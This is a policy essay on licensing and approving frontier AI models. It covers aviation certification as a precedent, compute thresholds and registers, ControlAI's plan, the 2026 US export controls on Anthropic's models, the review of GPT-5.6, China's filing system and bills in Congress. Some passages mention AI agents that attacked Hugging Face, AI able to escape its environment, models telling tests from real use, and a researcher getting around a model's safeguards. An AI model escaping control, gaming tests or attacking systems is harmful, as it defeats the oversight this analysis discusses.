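2. During monitored training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to demonstrate each one.
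3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments, and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator states the conditions under which the developer may release it and the measures that must continue afterwards.

Each model has its own list of requirements, so the list could cover an ability that no legislator had foreseen. Salvador admits that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list or design reliable experiments for it. A developer might also avoid the process by using a model only inside the company, and a computing threshold might apply to many harmless models.

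To support the aviation approach, Salvador cites a figure of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That figure is out of date, because 67 people died in January 2025 when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington. It also leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the worst recent failure of the FAA's certification, because they happened abroad.

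Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier versions of the 737, which affected its handling. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading set it off on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the pilots fought it until the plane hit the sea. On 10 March 2019 a faulty reading set it off on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and America did not let it fly again until November 2020.

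The FAA had certified the MAX in 2017, but Boeing employees did much of the checking. American law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's staff to act for the agency, because the manufacturer has the expertise and the FAA could never hire enough engineers. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's authorised unit, and an FAA office of around 45 supervised them. An international review in 2019 found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of its authorised staff.

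Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The company assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and react within about four seconds. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. Boeing also got the agency to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most pilots had never heard of it before the first crash.

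Defenders of delegation can fairly point out that airliners became extraordinarily safe under the same system. Still, the case is a worrying precedent for AI. Aircraft engineers had a century of experience, a numerical safety target and a legal duty to satisfy the FAA, but none of these stopped a late change to one piece of software. AI developers make such changes all the time, and they hold an even larger share of the relevant expertise. Some American legislators favour licensed private auditors, who would not be on the developer's staff but might still depend on it for work.

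In December 2020 Congress let the FAA keep delegating approvals to manufacturers, but with limits. The FAA must now check the underlying assumptions about how pilots will behave before it lets a manufacturer approve a critical design feature. An AI regulator could similarly leave the thousands of routine tests to the developer's staff and examine for itself the few assumptions those tests depend on, such as that the model cannot tell a test from real use.

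## Proposals to license training and register computing power

An agency that licensed AI training would have to decide which projects needed a licence before anyone knew what the finished model could do. Most proposals since 2023 would base that decision on computing power, measured as either the total used to train a model or the speed of the cluster that trains it.

### The argument for acting before release

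In the full version of their 2023 white paper, Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons to regulate a model throughout its life, not only once the public can use it: its abilities are unpredictable, users find ways around its safeguards, and models spread quickly. In February 2023, for example, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms.

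The risk of theft is the most direct reason to license training itself. Hackers or spies can copy a model's weights before release, and refusing a release licence afterwards would not get them back. Two other reasons are that developers deploy models internally and try them out on paid testers before launch.

Anderljung and colleagues found precedents for official approval at this stage. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before its test flights, and most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections.

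Several of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim. The authors thought licensing was justified only where an activity could cause large-scale harm and lighter rules could not control it, and that it might be excessive for the models of 2023. They wanted governments to invest in standards and tests first, because officials need something to check licence applications against.

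In September 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing framework, which Blumenthal's office published. It would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have needed programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The body could have audited applicants and would have run a public database of models and serious incidents. The framework did not say whether a company needed the licence before training or only before release, and it set no threshold for which general-purpose models counted as sophisticated.

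*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) set out the stages more clearly. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing, would need a licence for its data centres. OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. Smith also considered a cheaper version that required only a licence at release, which would depend on how the developer had trained the model. That would give developers a reason to take security seriously, but officials might not discover poor security until after a theft.

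Congress adopted none of this. In 2024 four other senators proposed federal oversight of the same three stages, as Senator Reed's office announced in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. By 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal had narrowed their own plan to a bill on testing. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), developers of models above 10^26 FLOP would have to join a federal evaluation programme, and would pay $1 million a day for operating a model without clearance.

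### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, has published one of the more detailed licensing plans. The plan, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes a separate licence for each stage.

| Licence | Who needs it | What the applicant must show or do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers planning a training run above 10^25 FLOP | Present a detailed plan for reducing risks, including how to shut down a system that poses an unacceptable risk |
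| Compute | Cloud companies and data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second | Track the hardware and check who the customers are |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Show that any changes to the model still meet the safety rules |

Suppose a start-up wants to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It rents chips from a licensed cloud company, which must verify the start-up's identity, and submits its risk plan to the regulator before training. Later, another company builds a tool for summarising medical records on the finished model. If the tool adds no significant capability, the company gets an application licence automatically. A company that retrained the model to find flaws in software would probably face a review. In ControlAI's version for the United States, applicants must also declare their intended purposes and sectors, so that nobody can get a general-purpose model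 approved for one harmless use and then sell it for everything else.

The customer checks come from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed extending these rules to sellers of computing power, partly to warn governments of significant advances in AI.

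ControlAI proposes turning the national AI safety institutes, which several governments set up to study and test advanced models, into independent regulators. An AI Safety Board, advised by a group of scientists, would set the thresholds and could order a developer to shut down a model or application. In the American version, the president would nominate and the Senate would confirm a panel of commissioners split almost evenly between the parties, and industry fees could pay for the agency. Neither version sets a deadline for decisions or a level of acceptable risk. The board would have to choose that level, which legislators and standards committees have struggled to do.

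The plan also prohibits four things outright, even below the computing thresholds:

- AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks.
- AI for which nobody can make a robust safety case.
- AI that can escape its designated environment, or reach outside systems to a degree the regulator considers unsafe.
- AI that improves or develops other AI systems.

A developer that breaks these rules could lose its licences, have to delete its systems and face prosecution. The ban on escapes is relevant to the attack on Hugging Face. The ban on AI that develops other AI would be far more disruptive, because leading developers already use models to write much of the code for new ones.

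ControlAI has since put more weight on prohibition. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime in Britain to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, with sentences of up to life imprisonment. The bill would also create a register of major suppliers of AI computing. These suppliers would have to record who their customers are, how much computing each receives and, where known, what it is for. They would also have to report suspicions that a customer was breaking the ban. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government will not support it and is considering narrower measures.

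### Registering models and clusters

The United States briefly had a registration rule for frontier training, which required developers to report training runs but not to get permission for them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes the rule, set by President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Developers had to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP and disclose their cybersecurity and risk management. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP.

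Companies also had to report large computing clusters. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes the definition as a single data centre with very fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so there was little time to see whether the scheme worked.

The time a training run takes is its size divided by the speed of the cluster. A cluster at ControlAI's threshold of 10^17 FLOP per second needs 10^8 seconds, or about three years, to reach 10^25 FLOP. A cluster at the executive order's threshold of 10^20 FLOP per second needs 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how many Nvidia H100s would match each speed. The H100 is a widely used AI chip that performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second.

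| Cluster speed (FLOP per second) | Approximate number of H100 chips | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 100 | 3 years | 32 years |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 4 months | 3 years |
| 10^19 | 10,000 | 12 days | 4 months |
| 10^20 | 100,000 | 1 day | 12 days |

These times are for a cluster in which every chip works at full speed throughout. If the cluster runs at 40% of full speed, which is fairly typical, each time is two and a half times as long.

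ControlAI's threshold therefore looks too low if the aim is to identify clusters that could train a new frontier model. Few developers would spend three years on one run while chips and methods improved around them. A hundred H100s cost roughly $3 million in 2025, which universities and medium-sized companies can afford, so they would need licences too. A threshold of 10^18 FLOP per second would still cover the clusters that can reach 10^25 FLOP within a year, and would require far fewer licences.

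The case for 10^17 is stronger if the aim is to catch people modifying existing models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, 1% is 10^23 FLOP, which a 10^17 cluster could deliver in twelve days. But even this threshold is too high to find someone who only runs a stolen copy. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

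The executive order's threshold for registering clusters seems too high. A cluster running at 10^19 FLOP per second could reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold for reporting a model in four months without appearing on the register. Its owner would still have had to report the model, but the register would not have helped officials detect an owner who failed to do so. The mismatch was much worse for biological models, since a cluster with a thousandth of the computing power that required registration could reach their 10^23 FLOP threshold in twelve days.

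Registration is still practical because, as Barnett reports, relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. Officials could learn about most of it from a small number of companies. A register would also cover the computing power that developers use to run models, which a limit on training does not.

### How well training compute picks out dangerous models

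Training compute is a useful trigger for licensing because a developer can estimate it before a run starts, and an inspector can check the estimate against chips and electricity bills. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends using it to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny. However, a fixed threshold becomes less reliable over time because developers need less compute to reach the same capability.

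*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. If that continued, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^25 FLOP in three years using about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. The estimate is uncertain, and its range implies that the developer would need between a sixth and about a 250th of the original amount. Barnett cites a wider range of estimates, from 3 to 60 times less computing power each year.

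Algorithmic progress is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain for models of 2023's size (on a logarithmic scale) to the single switch from older networks to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The total gain was about 3,360-fold for large models but only about 8-fold for very small ones. A regulator that lowered its threshold by a fixed percentage each year could therefore be too strict for years and then suddenly far too lax.

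Compute thresholds already miss some well-known models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that competed with leading American ones, reportedly took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a third of ControlAI's threshold. Rahman cites estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for its much more capable successor, GPT-5. If these estimates are right, the 2023 order would not have required OpenAI to report GPT-5's training run.

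Developers have also begun to use more computing power outside pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. When legislators first considered thresholds, pre-training used roughly 99% of the computing power that went into training. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, observers estimated that later training stages used 10 to 20% and expected that share to rise. Those stages still count as training, but the computing that models such as o1 use to work on a question does not. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold regimes and found that none attaches any duty to it. Barnett's partial answer is that if a model needs enormous computing power to become dangerous in use, it will have to run on a large cluster, which officials could already be monitoring.

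Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, is another weakness. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training LaMA on answers from an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT. Anderljung and colleagues cite later research suggesting that such copies do not match the original, but distillation can still get a developer part of the way with a tiny fraction of the computing power. ControlAI's application licence would cover someone who modifies a licensed model, but probably not someone who only collects its answers.

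Cluster thresholds work best when developers train in one place. Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could instead spread a large training run over many smaller sites, at a higher cost. Rahman recommends tracking chips, encouraging whistleblowers, and registering clusters by memory as well as speed.

Sara Hooker, who co-wrote the 2023 white paper with 23 others, later called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted". Her criticism seems fair if a threshold is the only trigger and nobody can change it.

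### Moving the threshold or testing the model

Most defenders of thresholds expect regulators to adjust them. ControlAI's board could do so, and the European Commission must keep the EU's 10^25 presumption up to date. The difficulty is deciding whether to raise or lower them. Bengio and colleagues report that the computing power used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A regulator would have to raise its threshold 125-fold in three years to keep covering only the frontier, but lower it about twentyfold, going by the central estimate, to keep covering every model with a particular dangerous ability.

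Lowering the threshold is the logical choice for a danger such as help with a pathogen, because the ability does not become safer when better models appear. But each reduction extends the rules to more companies and smaller clusters. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting frontier development, warns that regulation based on computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett describes a regime that would also restrict research into more efficient training, which would be much more intrusive than licensing a few large developers.

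A law could instead apply to any model with dangerous abilities, whatever its training compute, as ControlAI's British bill does. The bill lists four skills that suggest a system is approaching superintelligence: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. In a prosecution for recklessness, the court would presume a substantial risk if the developer's work had materially improved one of these skills. An improvement is material if an expert would see it as a meaningful increase. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at finding security flaws, so the presumption could apply to almost every new frontier model.

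Ball and Ramakrishnan object more generally that a developer has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings the developer under regulation. Abilities are also hardest to judge during training, when a decision about a training licence would depend on that judgement.

Combining a computing threshold with testing avoids some of these problems. The threshold can determine which developers have to test their models, and the results can determine what they must do next. Developers above the threshold then gain nothing by choosing not to test. No one would have to test a dangerous model below the threshold, however, unless the regulator can add models individually, as the European Commission can.

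### Licensing the company

The spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in a Carnegie Endowment paper would avoid these measurement problems. Their sample wording counts what a company spent in the previous calendar year or plans to spend in the current one. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computing, or combine spending with a training threshold.

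Regulating the company would also avoid several arguments about definitions. If a rule applies to each new model, lawyers have to decide whether a retrained model, or two old models joined together, counts as new. A covered company could instead report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its systems, and report separately before a decision likely to increase the risk substantially. These duties would apply whether the company called the result a new model or an update.

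Ball and Ramakrishnan do not commit to particular duties, which could range from disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants. A government could therefore license the company, as it licenses a bank, and inspect its security and testing continuously. That would suit the pace of AI development better than reviewing every model separately. But a licensed company could start a dangerous training run without the regulator's specific approval, unless the licence required it.

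A developer might try to escape regulation by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have no comparable answer for dangerous models from smaller companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a metric that works today may not work as well in a year. Spending, like training compute, could fail as a metric if dangerous capabilities became cheap to develop. A register of computing clusters would help find some smaller developers, but only while they still needed a lot of chips. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that strict rules on possessing powerful models might then be necessary, although such rules would pose serious risks to personal liberty and might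 not work. Their most confident recommendation for that situation is massive investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

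## Government approval of model releases in practice: the United States and China

Congress enacted none of these licensing plans. Yet in June 2026, without any new statute, the Trump administration forced one developer to withdraw its best models and persuaded another to postpone a public launch. Since 2023, China has reviewed chatbots before release under published rules that mostly concern content.

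### The order of 2 June

The Information reported that Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026 and shared it only with selected partners. Officials then considered making government reviews of such models mandatory but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call (2026).

President Trump signed a milder executive order on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It sets up a process that developers can choose to join:

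1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on will count.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
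4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The order's test covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The order's disclaimer of compulsory licensing only prevents officials from using the section on frontier models to create a licence. Another clause expressly preserves their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

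### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic had just released two new models, Mythos 5 and a version for the general public, Fable 5. At 5:21 pm on 12 June it received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

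Two features of export law made this possible. Giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", and the department can impose a licence requirement on a single company through a private "is-informed" letter. It has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications but do not have to approve these letters (S&P Global, 2026).

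The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers behind the letter. A 2018 statute allows the government to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, explicitly including by informing a person that a licence is required. A regulation allows the government to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

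The department stretched both powers. It had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreign customers use software over the internet, without giving them the code, was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the department has no such authority now. A rule aimed at particular countries' spies is a strange basis for excluding every foreigner. Still, Mayer Brown thinks the department had some factual basis for fearing foreign military use, given what the models could reportedly do.

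Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the legal difficulty to how developers sell AI. Export law was written for things that move from one country to another, but Anthropic's weights stayed on American servers, and foreign customers could only use the model remotely.

The technical case for the letter is harder to judge, because the letter gave no details and was not published. Reddie reports that a researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. By Anthropic's account, the demonstration it saw revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic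 had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Kessler told Congress that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, and referred to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments.

Anthropic also wrote that it had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others. If so, this cooperation did not protect the company.

### How a company could appeal

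Anthropic could not safely ignore the letter, since a wilful breach of export controls can carry up to 20 years in prison. It could apply for a licence, but the government generally has up to 90 days to decide. It could also appeal within the department, but the appeal would go to the under secretary, who reported to the official who had signed the letter.

Companies had little more recourse in court. The 2018 statute exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, under which companies usually challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing among other things that officials had exceeded their powers. But the department dropped the controls soon afterwards, which probably left the court with little to decide.

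Anthropic negotiated instead. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence, and on 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models. In return, according to DW, Anthropic made several commitments, including one to detect and deal with security risks proactively. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

### GPT-5.6 and a clearance that officials denied

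While Anthropic's models were still restricted, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first such request to an American company before a release. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

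OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began a preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called this a short-term step that should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on 8 July that the company had received a green light. The public could use GPT-5.6 the next day, 13 days after the preview began. Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*

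A White House official disputed the report that the government had approved the release of GPT-5.6, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. In this case, that was legally correct, because nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI postponed its planned launch while the government tested the model, and released it once officials were satisfied.

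### The August framework and the December deadlines

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished on time, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House decided not to publish the framework, although the order classified only the benchmarking process.

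Outsiders know about the US framework mostly from people who attended briefings. In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), they describe a covered model as a closed one (its developer keeps the weights private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the framework limits employees' access to the model and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part.

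The framework exempts open models and rules out any interpretation that would restrict them after release. This is a serious gap because nobody can recall published weights.

Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right had called for the review framework to be published. Most of the companies that had read the rules were large, and a start-up building a powerful model might not know whether the government would expect to see it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026) listed basic uncertainties in *The Many Open Questions* about which models it covered and who had access to it.

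The administration next turned to written promises, announcing another executive order and an accord with industry on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to deal with the companies, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

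On 3 December the task force and the companies set the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before that auditor has examined anything.

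### Is it licensing without a statute?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single one does. The administration influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Congress never explicitly gave it that authority. Conner thinks the export controls on Anthropic also worked as a threat to every other developer, giving OpenAI good reason to accept a "voluntary" request two weeks later.

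Conner's main worry is abuse. Without published rules, a president could secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. He could also delay one company's model while letting a competitor in which his family had invested release its own. Officials might demand changes to a model's political content before allowing its release.

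Conner presents these cases as hypothetical. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional veto.

Administration officials reply that taking part is voluntary, and point to the disclaimer in the June order. They also say the danger is real. A model that can find unknown flaws and write working attacks could give hostile intelligence services a powerful weapon, and the government may know about threats that it can't discuss in public. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, but it objected that this action did not follow a transparent and fair process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

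Kessler's testimony in July weakened the claim that participation is voluntary. A congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's pathway. His answer supports Conner's reading better than anything in the order itself. The framework is voluntary on paper, but that word poorly describes the choice facing a developer whose model could be withdrawn by letter.

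Still, the system is less orderly than the word "licensing" suggests. A licensed reactor operator knows which permission it needs, whom to ask and what evidence to submit, whereas Anthropic released its models without knowing that it would need permission and then lost access to its market. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could use the same powers more predictably by publishing a temporary control that specifies the technical features that concern it. Every developer could then check its models against those features.

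### China's filing system

China requires a company to pass a government review before offering most chatbots to the public, but it does not license the training of frontier models. The review is part of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued with six other bodies in 2023. The review applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes nearly any general chatbot.

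China's "filing" process works in practice like a licence to release, although the official term suggests registration. Officials test the service, and the company has to wait until they accept the filing before releasing it.

A company in Shanghai that had built a chatbot would first assess it against a technical standard, or pay an outside body to do so. It would then send the regulator's Shanghai office the results, its test questions, a list of blocked keywords and information about the training data. The local office would check the documents, test the chatbot and pass the case to the national regulator for a final decision. A company that builds an app on a model already on the register can usually complete a simpler local registration.

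The standard of February 2024 lists 31 risks. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The others include discrimination, breaches of business ethics, violations of privacy and other rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The main pass marks are simple:

| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
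|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last test includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions. A national standard with the same general approach replaced this one in November 2025.

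The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 611 by 1 November 2025, an average of about one a day over those ten months. Individual developers can still wait months. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August. An employee of another Chinese developer told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed at first for reasons that were not very clear, and that the process took months.

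Very little of the review concerns catastrophic risk. The 2024 standard urged developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malicious software or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these. A government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control in more detail, but it is voluntary. The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not require a review of an experimental agent like those that attacked Hugging Face.

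### Speed, secrecy and political pressure

The American cases suggest that official approval need not take years. The government dealt with GPT-5.6 in 13 days and lifted the controls on Anthropic's models in 18 days, whereas an 18-month review is considered fast for a nuclear reactor. But cabinet members were personally involved, officials were focusing on one kind of danger, and they had only two companies to deal with. Officials might be slower if five developers submitted models in the same month. The speed of the reviews also does not show that they were good, since outsiders do not know what evidence would have led officials to refuse.

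China handles far more applications than the United States because it checks whether a model's answers are acceptable, which is easier than testing for dangerous capabilities. A tester can read 1,000 answers and count the unacceptable ones. To find out whether a model could break into a power grid, the tester has to draw out its full abilities, and one success may matter more than 999 failures. The Chinese system is therefore better evidence that a government can review many chatbots than that it can test many models for dangerous capabilities.

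Some secrecy is reasonable in both countries, because developers could prepare their models for published questions and a detailed cyber test might help attackers. But China publishes its list of risks and its pass marks, while companies and officials keep their test questions private. The American government could likewise publish the definition of a covered model, the time limit for a review and the appeal process without revealing its test questions.

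Political control is one of the stated purposes of China's review, so officials can misuse it even while following their own rules. The government can also use approval as leverage in negotiations. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had stalled an application from Apple and its partner Alibaba to offer AI features on iPhones in China, as trade relations with the United States worsened.

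The evidence is mixed on whether US officials were targeting Anthropic in particular. The Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Just Security reports speculation that the June letter was part of the same conflict. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests instead that officials were worried about any model with similar abilities. Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request, which could reflect hostility to Anthropic or the fact that its models were already on sale. Outsiders could not tell which, because the letter was private.

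A statute could make favouritism easier to detect by requiring written reasons, the same criteria for every developer and a prompt appeal to a court. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put approval into law. A statute would not keep politics out entirely, as the president's dismissal of a nuclear commissioner in 2025 showed, but a developer could compare an official's decision with a published rule and ask a judge to overturn the decision.

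## Three bills before the US Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would give officials a statutory power to stop a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act would have government-licensed private inspectors assess the largest developers. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government testers inside the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares the three. Each bill would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and Congress has passed none of them.

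Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first of the three bills, the FRONTIER Act, in July with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages, which Policy Gradients says drew heavy criticism for overriding state laws.

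### Three sizes of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. It sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous three years. Developers in a higher tier also have all the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
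|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold | Publish a report on each new model by launch; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; normally send officials a summary of risks from internal use every three months |
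| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation for continuous assessment |

A developer must meet both tests to enter a higher tier. A company that had spent $20 billion on research but sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier and would not need a framework, auditor or verifier. That is a strange result, given how much of the bill deals with internal use. A rich company's research subsidiary would not avoid the higher tiers this way, because the bill counts the revenue and spending of affiliates.

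Another weakness is that the regulator, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Congress would have to amend the law to cover dangerous models trained with less computing power.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the one in California's SB 53, including its thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion of property damage. But it adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons a model might help someone make. It would therefore cover a criminal who uses a model to build a tool for attacking hospitals, which SB 53 seems not to cover. The bill excludes information that is already public in much the same form.

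One clause in effect requires registration, though it is worded like a licensing requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which contains only the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. The under secretary has no stated grounds for rejecting the statement. Developers must pay a fee, and the penalty for failing to file is $10,000 a day.

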